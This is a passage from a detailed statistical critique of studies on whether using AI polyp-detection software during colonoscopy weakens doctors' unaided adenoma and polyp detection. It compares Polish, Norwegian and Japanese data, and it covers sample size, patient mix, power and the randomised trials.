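| Inexperienced 1 | 22.9% (22 of 96) | 28.0% (28 of 100) | 17.6% (3 of 17) | -5.3 |
| Inexperienced 2 | 46.2% (48 of 104) | 49.5% (53 of 107) | 37.2% (35 of 94) | -8.9 |
| Inexperienced 3 | 35.8% (38 of 106) | 47.5% (48 of 101) | 44.6% (50 of 112) | +8.8 |
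| Inexperienced 4 | 22.0% (20 of 91) | 23.2% (16 of 69) | 12.0% (3 of 25) | -10.0 |
| Inexperienced 5 | 30.6% (30 of 98) | 32.6% (30 of 92) | 30.5% (25 of 82) | -0.1 |
| Inexperienced 6 | 36.6% (26 of 71) | 47.0% (47 of 100) | 40.2% (53 of 132) | +3.5 |
| Inexperienced 7 | 28.6% (32 of 112) | 42.7% (35 of 82) | 28.6% (4 of 14) | 0.0 |
| Experienced 1 | 36.1% (78 of 216) | 34.3% (73 of 213) | 28.5% (74 of 260) | -7.6 |
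| Experienced 2 | 37.3% (31 of 83) | 35.0% (36 of 103) | 38.3% (41 of 107) | +1.0 |
| Experienced 3 | 11.6% (11 of 95) | 13.0% (13 of 100) | 9.4% (11 of 117) | -2.2 |
| Experienced 4 | 28.6% (93 of 325) | 20.5% (64 of 312) | 25.1% (64 of 255) | -3.5 |
| Experienced 5 | 14.3% (13 of 91) | 22.0% (22 of 100) | 27.7% (13 of 47) | +13.4 |
| Experienced 6 | 29.4% (78 of 265) | 31.9% (83 of 260) | 31.3% (81 of 259) | +1.8 |

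Pedersen and colleagues describe three of the inexperienced doctors as "deskilled", two as unchanged and two as "upskilled". They describe three of the experienced doctors as "deskilled" and three as "upskilled". The data are too weak to support these labels, since none of the 13 changes is large enough on its own to rule out chance. The first inexperienced doctor in the table was labelled "deskilled" based on 17 examinations. One more patient with a polyp of 5 mm or more would have raised that doctor's rate to 23.5%, just above where it started, and changed the label to "upskilled".

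The even split between rises and falls is evidence against a large effect on every doctor, but weaker evidence against a small one. If every doctor had lost two or three points, several would still have appeared to improve.

There were only six experienced doctors, so their combined result also depends on individuals. A simple calculation that holds each doctor's share of the work constant gives an odds ratio of 0.91 for the last phase against the first, close to the published 0.93. Leaving out the doctor whose rate rose from 14.3% to 27.7% lowers it to about 0.88, while leaving out the one whose rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5% raises it to 1.00, meaning no change. The researchers, like the Polish group, appear to have assumed that AI shifts everyone equally, so the published interval may again be too narrow.

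### Why a rise of four points became no change

The inexperienced group's raw PDR-5 was 4.4 points higher after AI than before it. The published odds ratio is 1.03, compared with about 1.22 from the raw counts (173 findings in 476 patients after AI and 216 in 678 before), which on their own would suggest modest learning.

The difference arises because the doctors' shares of the examinations changed between phases. Four of the seven (numbers 2, 3, 5 and 6 in the table) did 420 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. Before AI, those four had a combined PDR-5 of 37.5%, compared with 24.7% for the other three. The other three did 44% of the group's colonoscopies in the first phase and 12% in the last, so the group's average would have risen even if no doctor's detection rate had changed.

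If each doctor had kept their first-phase rate but done their last-phase number of examinations, the group's rate would have been 35.8%, compared with the actual 36.3%. So about 3.9 of the 4.4 points came from the change in who did the examinations, and only half a point came from doctors finding more than before. The researchers' model makes a similar correction by comparing doctors with themselves, and its figure of 1.03 is the better estimate.

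This also means the result for inexperienced doctors rests almost entirely on four people. The other three contributed 56 examinations after AI, far too few to show whether their skills had declined or improved.

### What the null result can exclude

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that nothing changed, or that the study was too small to detect the change. A trial with 20 patients in each phase would very probably have found "no significant deskilling" too. The confidence interval is more useful than the significance test because its lower end gives the largest loss reasonably compatible with the data.

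Before AI, the experienced doctors' odds of a finding were 304 to 771, or 0.394. Multiplying these odds by the lower limit of 0.76 gives 0.300, which corresponds to a PDR-5 of 23.1%. Multiplying them by the upper limit of 1.12 gives a PDR-5 of 30.6%. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about five percentage points, nearly a fifth of their original rate, to a rise of about two.

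For the inexperienced doctors, the limits of 0.79 and 1.34 correspond to rates of 27.0% and 38.5%, compared with a starting rate of 31.9%, so a fall of about five points is again possible, as is a rise of almost seven. The range is narrower for all 13 doctors together, whose odds ratio was 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11). That excludes a fall of much more than four points from their starting rate of 29.7%, but the average could hide a loss in one group and a gain in the other.

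The trial had less statistical power than planned. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% required 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group. The standard formula gives about 1,376, twice as many. Their figure, and the 87% power they report after raising the total to 5,000, are right only if the two groups are combined, but the primary outcomes concerned each group separately.

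With the trial's final sample sizes, a true five-point fall between the first and last phases would have produced a statistically significant result about 75% of the time in the experienced group and about 45% in the inexperienced group. A true three-point fall in the experienced group would have gone undetected about two-thirds of the time.

To show that AI does no meaningful harm, researchers would have to choose the largest fall in detection they would tolerate, then collect enough data for the confidence interval to exclude it. With a limit of three percentage points and a starting detection rate of 28.3%, they would need about 3,500 unaided colonoscopies in each phase to have an 80% chance of success if AI truly had no effect. The experienced doctors did fewer than 1,100.

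The article's conclusion that the researchers observed no upskilling or deskilling is accurate, but the data do not support the broader claim that AI does not deskill doctors.

### The missing adjustment for patients

The abstract describes the comparisons between phases as adjusted for patients' characteristics. The 1.43 for inexperienced doctors using AI was adjusted, from 1.37, but the before-and-after comparison, which tests for deskilling, does not appear to have been.

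Pedersen and colleagues began by testing each variable separately. They put a variable into the combined model, which adjusts for everything else, only if its p value in the first test was below 0.1. The change from the first phase to the last did not reach that threshold in either group, so it dropped out. In the article's table for these two phases, the column of adjusted results has entries for sex, age and reason for referral, but only a dash for the phase after AI. The 1.03 and 0.93 come from the earlier column. They allow for which doctor did the examination but not for who the patient was. (The caption of one figure refers to multivariable results, but the tables give no adjusted odds ratio for the last phase.)

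Such a rule can be a reasonable way to choose background variables, but applying it to the effect under study can hide that effect. Suppose detection fell by three points because of AI and rose by three because the patients had more polyps. The first test would show no change, so the researchers would drop the phase and never run the adjusted analysis that could reveal the loss.

PDR-5 is much lower in patients with inflammatory bowel disease than in those under surveillance, and rises steeply with age. *Differences in colonoscopy performance among four endoscopy centers in Western Norway* (Pedersen, Engjom and colleagues, 2025) analysed registry records of 14,765 patients from 2020 and 2021 and found a PDR-5 of 11.1% in people under 40 and about 36% in those aged 60 or older.

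The inexperienced doctors' mix of patients changed in ways that should have raised detection. Their median age went from 56 in the first phase to 61 in the last. The share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 25.8% to 15.1%, and the share under surveillance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. But the share of women also rose, from 50.6% to 54.6%, which should have lowered detection slightly.

A rough calculation from the trial's own estimates suggests that the changes in patients' age, sex and reason for referral would together raise the odds of a finding by about 18% even if the doctors performed exactly as before. Dividing the odds ratio of 1.03 by 1.18 gives about 0.87, equivalent to a fall from 31.9% to about 29%.

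That correction is probably too large. The model already adjusts for each doctor's usual rate, which partly reflects the patients that doctor usually sees. In the registry study, inflammatory bowel disease was the reason for 31.2% of colonoscopies at the university clinic and 1.3% at the private practice. If the doctors who saw most of these patients did few colonoscopies in the last phase, the group's mix of patients would have changed while each remaining doctor's stayed much the same. Results by doctor and type of patient would settle this, but the article does not include them. A decline of a few points among the inexperienced doctors is therefore possible, though nothing in the data indicates one. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that the change in patients may have influenced the result.

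The mix of patients seen by the experienced doctors changed much less. Their median age was 59 in both phases, and the main difference was that the share of surveillance patients fell from 11.4% to 8.0%. This should have lowered PDR-5 by roughly half a percentage point, so it might explain part of the small fall from 28.3% to 27.2%. Adjusting for patient mix would barely change the odds ratio of 0.93.

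### Practice, awareness and size judged by eye

Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. This matters most for the inexperienced doctors, whose average examinations in the first and last phases were about 17 months apart. If practice alone would have improved their detection over that time, finding no change could mean that AI had prevented the improvement.

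It is uncertain how much they should have improved. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' adenoma detection stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, and other research in which adequate detection required 325 colonoscopies in male patients and 539 in female patients. Some of the seven were probably still learning and others were not. Pedersen and colleagues also found that time since a doctor's first examination in the trial had no significant effect on PDR-5. But every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so time and phase advanced together, and a statistical model can't separate their effects well. They raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues.

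Pedersen and colleagues nevertheless write that their results argue against an erosion of skills "at least for nonexperienced endoscopists". The experienced endoscopists provide better evidence. They did more than twice as many examinations after AI, their mix of patients changed less, and because they had each done over 1,000 colonoscopies, they are less likely to have been improving fast enough to mask a loss of skill.

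Timing could also hide a brief effect. For the experienced doctors, the average unaided examination in the last phase came about four months after the average examination with AI, so a loss of skill that disappeared within weeks would barely show in the results. Pedersen and colleagues give this as one reason their result differs from the Polish one.

The doctors knew which phase they were in and had agreed to let the researchers use their results. Some may have searched harder in the last phase because they knew the trial was testing whether they had learned something, which would make unaided detection look better than it is in ordinary work. The doctors also reported their own findings. In the registry study, the share of outpatient colonoscopies that reached the national registry in 2021 ranged from 62.3% to 92.7% across hospitals. The trial's doctors had instruction in registering data,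 so their reporting was probably more complete, but any differences between phases in what went unreported would bias the comparison.

Judging polyp size by eye has little effect on the comparison between phases if a doctor's error stays constant, because it affects every phase about equally. The comparison becomes less reliable if the doctor's judgement changes. Inexperienced doctors, for example, may overestimate size. If they became better at judging it as the trial went on, their PDR-5 would fall even if they found just as many polyps. Pedersen and colleagues give overestimation as one of two possible explanations for why this group had a higher PDR-5 than the experienced doctors throughout. The other is that they inspected the bowel more carefully. Their median withdrawal time was 10 minutes, against 9 for the experienced doctors, counting only examinations without biopsies or polyp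 removal.

PDR-5 excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so the trial's results are most informative about larger ones, which are more dangerous and harder to miss.

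## Whether the two studies conflict

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right, because the studies tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. But the difference between the results could also be due to chance, the decline in the Polish study may have had little to do with AI, or the Norwegian trial may have missed a small loss of skill.

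| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the unaided test | On days without AI, in the same months as days with it | After the AI phase had ended |
| Outcome | ADR | PDR-5 |
| Doctors | 19, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies | 6 with more than 1,000 (experienced), 7 with 100 to 1,000 (inexperienced) |
| AI system | ENDO-AID | GI Genius |
| Patients | Diagnostic, without inflammatory bowel disease | Routine outpatients, including inflammatory bowel disease |
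| Unaided colonoscopies, before and after | 795 and 648 | Experienced: 1,075 and 1,045. Inexperienced: 678 and 476 |
| AI-assisted colonoscopies per doctor | At least 39 | Experienced: 181. Inexperienced: 93 |
| Unadjusted odds ratio (95% CI) | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The experienced doctors in the two countries were more alike than the table suggests. Budzyń and colleagues counted experience from graduation, so the Polish doctors' average of 27.6 years puts their average age in the early fifties. The experienced Norwegian doctors had an average age of 50.7.

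### One significant result and one that is not

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer prevention, calls the research on deskilling inconsistent because one study suggested a loss and the other found no change. But a significant and a non-significant result can easily come from the same underlying effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference of 15 has a standard error of about 14, so it could well be due to chance.

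To find out whether two results differ, researchers have to test the difference between them. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, explain how to do this from published odds ratios and their confidence intervals. The first step is to take natural logarithms of the odds ratios and interval limits, because the errors in an odds ratio are roughly symmetrical only on the log scale. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so dividing its width on that scale by 3.92 gives the standard error.

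| Step | Polish doctors | Experienced Norwegian doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Its logarithm | -0.357 | -0.073 |
| Logarithms of the interval's two ends | -0.598 and -0.105 | -0.274 and 0.113 |
| Standard error | 0.126 | 0.099 |

The two logarithms differ by 0.28, with a standard error of √(0.126² + 0.099²), or 0.16. Dividing 0.28 by 0.16 gives a z value of about 1.8, which corresponds to a p value of about 0.08. If the true odds ratio were the same in both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The Polish odds ratio is 0.75 times the Norwegian one, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.03.

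This comparison leaves out the inexperienced Norwegian doctors because the Polish study had no doctors like them. Including all 13 Norwegian doctors lowers the p value from 0.08 to about 0.04, which crosses the conventional 0.05 threshold but barely changes the evidence. Either way, there is some reason to think the results differ, but not enough to be confident. A p value of 0.08 doesn't show that the results agree, since Altman and Bland warn that tests of this kind often miss real differences.

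The calculation is also rough. ADR and PDR-5 count different growths, so the same lapse in a doctor's search could change them by different amounts. The similar starting rates, an ADR of 28.4% for the Polish doctors and a PDR-5 of 28.3% for the experienced Norwegians, are a coincidence. Both published intervals are probably too narrow, and wider ones would make the gap between the studies less significant. The test also accounts only for chance and cannot correct for a change in the patients.

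### Between AI days, or after AI

The Polish doctors used AI on and off throughout their study. The trial randomised whole days to AI or no AI, according to Clínic Barcelona's *Artificial intelligence in Colonoscopy for canCEr PrevenTion (ACCEPT)*, so a doctor might use AI on Monday, work without it on Tuesday and use it again on Wednesday. The Norwegian doctors, by contrast, worked with AI for a long period and then without it for another long period.

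Published accounts often blur this difference. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal Endoscopy, describes the fall in the Polish study as following the withdrawal of CADe. It also places the fall especially among less experienced doctors, though the study included none. In their December 2025 reply to letters, Budzyń and colleagues themselves wrote of "reduced performance following AI withdrawal", which describes the Norwegian design better than their own.

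Pedersen and colleagues use the difference to reconcile the two results. They argue that exposure to AI should have a stronger effect on doctors who are still using it, and that the Polish loss may be a "temporal phenomenon that disappears over time after CADe is removed". The trial cannot test this directly because the researchers planned no unaided colonoscopies during the AI phase. They offered the explanation after seeing both results.

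Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both papers, also coordinates OperA, the research project behind ACCEPT. He therefore knows the Polish design well, but he also has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation in which both of his papers are right. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), which Nature published 15 days after the Norwegian results, he says that more studies are needed to confirm the loss of skill reported in the Polish study, but that users of AI should know they risk losing skills. The article doesn't mention the Norwegian study.

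### How much AI each group had used

The Norwegian doctors had used AI far more than the Polish doctors by the time they worked without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors had used it in 181 colonoscopies each and the inexperienced ones in 93 each, compared with about 39 for each Polish doctor.

The Polish figure is a minimum because it omits screening examinations and the first 100 colonoscopies at each of the four clinics after AI arrived. If AI was on for all 400 of those early colonoscopies, the average rises to about 60 per doctor. Screening would add little, because the doctors had little more than five weeks to screen anyone with AI. ACCEPT enrolled its first participant in November 2021, according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*, and Poland suspended screening on 1 January. At the pace of an average Polish centre, the four clinics would have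 screened about 230 people in that time, or 12 per doctor even if AI was on for all of them. These generous assumptions give a total of about 70 per doctor, still well under half of what the experienced Norwegians did.

The Norwegian doctors also had less unaided practice. They used the software for every colonoscopy in the trial's AI phase, while the Polish doctors did almost half of theirs without it. If doctors lose skill gradually as AI does more of their searching, the Norwegians should have lost more than the Poles. Pedersen and colleagues' explanation works only if the loss depends on how recently doctors used AI, or on switching between working with and without it, and hardly at all on how much they used it.

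The Norwegian data allow a crude check on whether the amount of AI use matters. Three of the experienced doctors did an average of 262 colonoscopies with AI, and their combined unaided PDR-5 fell from 30.9% before AI to 28.3% after it. The other three did about 100 each, and theirs rose from 20.4% to 24.0%. This is the pattern one would expect if heavier use did more harm, but with six doctors it could easily be chance. One doctor, whose rate nearly doubled on only 47 examinations in the last phase, also accounts for much of the rise among the lighter users.

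### Less care on days without AI

If the fall in detection is temporary, the most natural explanation is that doctors get used to the AI's boxes and search less carefully on days without them. Shazia Siddique, who discussed the Polish study for UCSF, interprets it this way, suggesting that vigilance can slip once the AI is off. If so, the fall should appear within weeks of AI's arrival, even after modest use, and disappear once doctors know they won't be using AI again. The speed of the Polish fall and the absence of a clear fall in Norway both fit this explanation.

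The Polish results on AI days fit this explanation less well. If doctors slackened only when the AI was off, they should have found adenomas on AI days at least as often as in the autumn before it arrived. They found at least one adenoma in 25.3% of patients on AI days, compared with 28.4% in the autumn. The adjusted odds ratio for AI days compared with the autumn was 0.80 (0.63 to 1.02), so the difference may be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from what this explanation predicts. The explanation could still hold if the doctors also searched less carefully on AI days and the software made up for only part of the loss, but then the problem would be broader than a lapse on days without AI.

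A Japanese hospital resembles the Polish clinics more closely than the Norwegian trial does. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed colonoscopies there for three years after the hospital had installed CADe in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, the hospital performed colonoscopies both with and without AI, yet unaided detection did not decline over time. If alternating between the two reliably made doctors careless, it should have done so there. The result is weaker evidence against a sudden early drop, which a three-year trend could easily obscure.

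*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, suggests that deskilling may matter less when doctors keep using AI. If so, the Polish doctors were still adjusting, and their unaided detection should have recovered with continued use. The Polish study ended after about three months, too soon to show whether it did.

### A skill that fades and comes back

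The Polish doctors may instead have lost some of their ability to recognise adenomas, and the Norwegians may have lost some too and then regained it through unaided practice. A clinic could distinguish this from carelessness because a reminder to search thoroughly would not restore detection at once, the loss should grow with the amount of AI use, and detection should start low after AI is removed and then climb.

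People can regain some skills quickly. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* followed novices who took a microsurgery course and then went a year without training. They kept about 76% of the speed they had gained, and they recovered most of the lost speed on an immediate second attempt. Their error counts and quality ratings did not recover as fully. The Polish doctors, however, were veterans who never stopped doing unaided colonoscopies.

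The timing of the Norwegian trial limits how long such a loss could have lasted. The experienced doctors' average examination after the AI phase came about four months after their average examination with AI. The two phases had similar numbers of examinations, so if they ran back to back at an even pace, each lasted about four months, and a typical examination in the last phase came about two months after the doctor stopped using AI.

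If detection was six points lower on the first day without AI and then recovered steadily, the table would show only the average loss over the whole phase.

| Time to full recovery | Average loss over a four-month phase |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.8 points |
| Two months | 1.5 points |
| Four months | 3.0 points |
| No recovery | 6.0 points |

The experienced doctors' PDR-5 fell by 1.1 points, which is equally consistent with no loss of skill and with a loss that recovered within one or two months. The margin of error extends to a fall of about five points, so even a recovery that took four months is possible. Only a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely.

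Pedersen and colleagues could look for a recovery by comparing the first weeks of the last phase with the later ones, which their article does not do. The first month would include only about 250 examinations by experienced doctors, enough to detect a six-point drop about half the time. So far, neither study directly supports the idea that the skill fades and returns, and the exposure figures count against it.

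### A Polish fall with another cause

The two studies may not conflict if something other than AI lowered detection in Poland, such as the change in patients after screening stopped. That cause should have lowered detection on days with AI as well as days without it, and doctors elsewhere should show no similar fall. The low detection rate on the Polish AI days and the Norwegian result are both consistent with this explanation.

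Those AI days give a rough idea of how much of the fall this could explain. The patients on AI days and on unaided days should have been similar. Detection on AI days was about three points below the autumn rate, and detection on unaided days was another three points below that. How to divide the six-point fall depends on how much the software helped:

- If it added nothing, as seems to have been the case for the experienced Norwegians, about three points of the fall affected both kinds of day and about three were specific to working without AI.
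- If it added three points, detection without its help would have fallen by six points on both kinds of day, leaving nothing for a lapse on unaided days to explain.

Each of these three-point gaps has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the division is only illustrative. It also assumes that the doctors searched as carefully on AI days as they had in the autumn. If they did not, AI could still have caused the whole decline. Even so, the simplest reading of the Polish figures is that at least part of the decline was unrelated to whether the AI was on that day, and a change in patients would produce that pattern.

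The Polish clinics may already have the records to check whether the patients or AI caused the drop in unaided detection. The suspension of screening lasted until December 2022. If the clinics kept alternating AI by date after screening resumed, their 2023 records should include colonoscopies done without it. Detection in those colonoscopies should have recovered if the patients were the cause, but stayed low if AI was the cause and its effect lasts as long as doctors keep using it.

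### A loss that the Norwegian trial missed

The two intervals overlap for odds ratios between 0.76 and 0.90, which correspond to a fall of roughly two to five percentage points from a detection rate of about 28%. A true loss of that size would be compatible with both studies, though smaller than the Polish estimate and larger than the Norwegian one. It would also be too small for the Norwegian trial to detect reliably.

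If we assume both studies estimate the same effect, averaging them with more weight on the more precise one gives an odds ratio of 0.83 (0.72 to 0.97), a fall of about three and a half percentage points. But this average includes any error caused by the Polish clinics' change in patients as part of the effect of AI. A standard method that allows the true effect to differ between the studies gives a similar estimate but a much wider interval, from 0.62 to 1.08, which includes the possibility of no effect.

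The doctors in the trial were experienced and may have paid little attention to the software's boxes, so the trial may also have missed a loss of skill that affects only doctors who rely on the software.

The Norwegian study's outcome measure could also have hidden a loss of skill. If doctors became worse only at finding adenomas smaller than 5 mm, the Polish ADR would fall, the Norwegian PDR-5 would not change, and the studies would not conflict. The count of advanced adenomas in Poland stayed level, which fits this explanation, though with a wide margin of error.

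Both groups could probably test this with data they already have. The Norwegian clinics sent the polyps they removed to a laboratory, so Pedersen and colleagues could calculate an ADR for each phase. Budzyń and colleagues collected details of each polyp from the Polish records. If those details include size, the group could calculate a PDR-5 and check whether it fell along with the ADR.

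## Longer clinical records and the randomised trials

The Polish and Norwegian studies cannot show what happens when doctors use AI for years. The closest evidence comes from the Japanese hospital, where unaided detection did not decline over three years. Far more studies have measured detection with the AI on. These studies matter here because the Polish group argues that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing doctors who are using it with doctors whose unaided skills it has already weakened.

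### Three years in Yokohama

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues studied colonoscopies performed at Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital divided patients equally between rooms with and without CADe. The division was not random, so the researchers used propensity score matching to pair patients from the two groups whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to be examined with CADe. This left 2,356 patients in each group.

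According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists did these examinations. The researchers left out novices and classed the rest by their ADR before AI was introduced, as "high detectors" if it was 25% or more and "low detectors" if it was lower.

The researchers tracked detection over time with a cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running score. The line moves down when a doctor finds an adenoma and up when the doctor finds none, by amounts that depend on a chosen standard of performance. After a long run of good results, the line falls below a limit that marks acceptable performance, and after a long run of poor ones it rises above a limit that marks unacceptable performance. The researchers tested the score in blocks of 50 colonoscopies, according to the conference version of the study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for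 Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025).

In the rooms without AI, the high detectors' line passed below the acceptable limit, which the researchers interpret as faster learning. The low detectors' line stayed between the two limits, which they interpret as no change, but a line there normally means the data are not yet conclusive. The evidence that unaided detection did not decline is therefore stronger for the high detectors than for the low detectors.

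The matched sample contains only about 44 unaided colonoscopies per doctor over the three years, less than one block of 50. The charts presumably pool the doctors in each group, so a change in which doctors did the colonoscopies could have moved the line, much as such a change raised the raw detection rate of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors.

A chart of this kind also compares doctors with a fixed standard rather than with their own past performance. Suppose the high detectors' unaided ADR was 38% before AI, fell to 32% in the first few weeks and stayed there. Their line would still have looked good against a standard of 25% for all three years. Misawa and colleagues reported an ADR of 32.4% without AI during the study. To rule out a sudden drop like the Polish one, they would have to compare that figure with the same doctors' unaided ADR before AI, in similar patients.

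### Doctors who might have improved anyway

All the doctors in the Yokohama study worked in a hospital with AI, so improvement through practice could have hidden a loss of skill, as in the Norwegian trial. If the high detectors would have gained four points without AI and actually gained two, the chart would still have shown an improvement even though AI had reduced their gain by two points. Leaving out novices reduces this problem, because experienced doctors improve more slowly, but does not remove it.

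Because the researchers sorted the doctors by their earlier ADR, regression to the mean should have lowered the high detectors' later rates and raised the low detectors'. This makes the high detectors' improvement a little more impressive and the low detectors' lack of change a little less reassuring.

The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes the study as the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong for a study without an unexposed comparison group. The editorial later makes this reassurance conditional on trials at several hospitals, and it notes that the research team included developers of CADe systems. Yuichi Mori co-wrote the Polish and Norwegian studies and the conference version of this study, so the teams behind the main studies of unaided detection overlap, though their results differ.

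### More cancers in the rooms without AI

In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, two British doctors, Henry and East, point out that in the Japanese data, doctors found more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the software may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

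The Japanese team gives the counts in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026). Doctors found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 adenomas with high-grade dysplasia (the most abnormal cells short of cancer) without AI and 72 with it. The reply also gives percentages, which fell from 1.8% without AI to 0.7% with it for cancers and from 4.6% to 3.0% for high-grade adenomas. The percentages without AI are too high to be shares of the 2,356 patients, and look like shares of all the growths found. Doctors find many more tiny growths with AI, which lowers the share of serious ones even if they find just as many.

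Per 100 patients, the difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears (3.4 without AI and 3.1 with it), but the difference in cancers remains (1.3 without AI and 0.7 with it). Chance alone would produce a gap in cancers that large about 3% of the time.

The Japanese team replies that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in some way the researchers had not measured. This explanation is more plausible than doctors overlooking 2 cm cancers because the software drew boxes on the screen. But if the patients did differ, the matching was incomplete, and the comparison between rooms with and without AI is less reliable. The trend in unaided detection is less affected, provided the mix of patients in the rooms without AI stayed steady. The team also concedes that it is hard to separate the software's direct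 effect from any skill the doctors gained by using it, because they worked both with and without AI throughout.

### Six newly trained endoscopists

Orzeszko and colleagues studied a different kind of exposure, the use of CADe during training. They examined the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each of six endoscopists performed after training. Three had trained with CADe and three without it. The ADR was 35.5% for those who had trained with it and 30.3% for the others. Those who had trained with CADe also withdrew the camera more slowly, taking nine minutes rather than eight, whereas one would expect faster withdrawal if AI had made them careless. However, the withdrawal time was missing for 38.2% of the examinations.

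The published confidence interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, accounts for the number of patients (6,000) but not the small number of doctors. Endoscopists' ADRs vary considerably whatever their training. If their true ADRs typically vary by about six points around the average, the average ADRs of two random groups of three would differ by at least five points about three times in ten. The study is therefore weak evidence that training with AI is beneficial, though it shows no sign of harm.

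### What AI adds while it is on

Randomised trials show a clear gain in detection. Zhang, Liu and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 28 trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised ADR by 20% in relative terms (for example, from 30% to 36%). AI also cut the adenoma miss rate by 55%. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny, and doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless.

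The gain is less certain when doctors already perform well. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at several centres with high detection rates, found that ADR was no worse with AI than without it, but not significantly better. In another trial, AI did not improve adenoma detection in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. The trial's first author, Robert Hüneburg, attributed this to the high quality of the examinations without AI, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*.

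Finding more adenomas does not necessarily mean finding more of the dangerous ones. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, discuss two large trials in people with a positive stool test. In both, AI helped doctors find more small growths but no more of the advanced ones. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that CADe reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

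Studies of routine practice give a less favourable picture than the trials. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies that found no significant difference in ADR. They also cite results from two clinics. In one, doctors could choose when to switch the software on, used it in 52.1% of examinations and did not improve. In the other, ADR fell after the clinic introduced AI.

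One of the larger recent records comes from Wenzhou Central Hospital in China. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared 5,390 colonoscopies from before the hospital introduced CADe with 12,214 from after it had equipped every room. ADR was 27.3% before and 29.5% with AI, an adjusted odds ratio of 1.12 (1.04 to 1.21). That is a relative gain of 8%, well under half the figure from the randomised trials. Doctors found advanced adenomas in 5.7% of patients before and 5.6% with AI. The record cannot test for deskilling directly, because it includes no unaided examinations from after AI was running in every room.

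Routine practice might show a smaller gain for several ordinary reasons. Doctors may pay more attention to the boxes during a trial than on a busy working day, and those who volunteer for trials may be keener on the technology. Before-and-after records like the one from Wenzhou also reflect any other changes at the hospital, which could raise or lower the measured gain. The Polish researchers propose a less obvious reason.

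### Were the comparison doctors already weakened?

In a typical trial of CADe, the same doctors examine some patients with AI and others without it, and the researchers treat the unaided examinations as equivalent to ordinary colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues doubt that they are. If working with AI makes doctors worse at examining patients without it, the unaided examinations will be worse than ordinary colonoscopy, and the trial will overstate the benefit of AI.

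They illustrate the argument with data from their own clinics. Unaided ADR was 28.4% before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, when ADR with AI was 25.3% (186 of 734 patients). A conventional trial would have compared only the two later figures and shown that AI raised ADR by 2.9 points, a relative gain of 13%. But ADR with AI was still 3.1 points lower than the unaided rate before AI.

The apparent gain in a trial is the sum of two parts. One is the difference between a doctor using AI and the same doctor before any exposure to it. The other is the loss in the doctor's unaided detection since then. In the Polish data:

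*apparent gain* = (25.3 − 28.4) + (28.4 − 22.4) = −3.1 + 6.0 = 2.9 points

Taken at face value, this is worse than deskilling alone, because it would mean that patients at these clinics were less likely to have an adenoma found than in the autumn, even on days when the AI was running.

But neither the 3.1-point fall nor the 2.9-point gain is statistically significant, so the figures are too uncertain to support that conclusion.

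The argument also depends on comparisons with the autumn, which may be distorted because the patients changed after Poland suspended screening. If the clinics did allocate AI by date throughout, that change affected days with and without AI alike. It would then distort the comparison between those days least, and that is the comparison Budzyń and colleagues distrust.

The effect they propose could be large enough to matter. For weaker unaided performance to explain the entire 20% gain in the randomised trials, doctors working without AI would need to have lost about a sixth of their normal detection rate. The Polish doctors' unaided ADR fell by about a fifth. But the loss would have to average about a sixth across all the trials, including those where doctors first used the software on the day enrolment began and examined many of their unaided patients before they could have come to rely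 on it.

In their December 2025 reply to letters, Budzyń and colleagues add that many observational studies have found no benefit from AI. This supports their argument only where the doctors in the comparison group had not yet used AI. An observational study that compares aided and unaided examinations by the same doctors in the same months has the same weakness as a trial.

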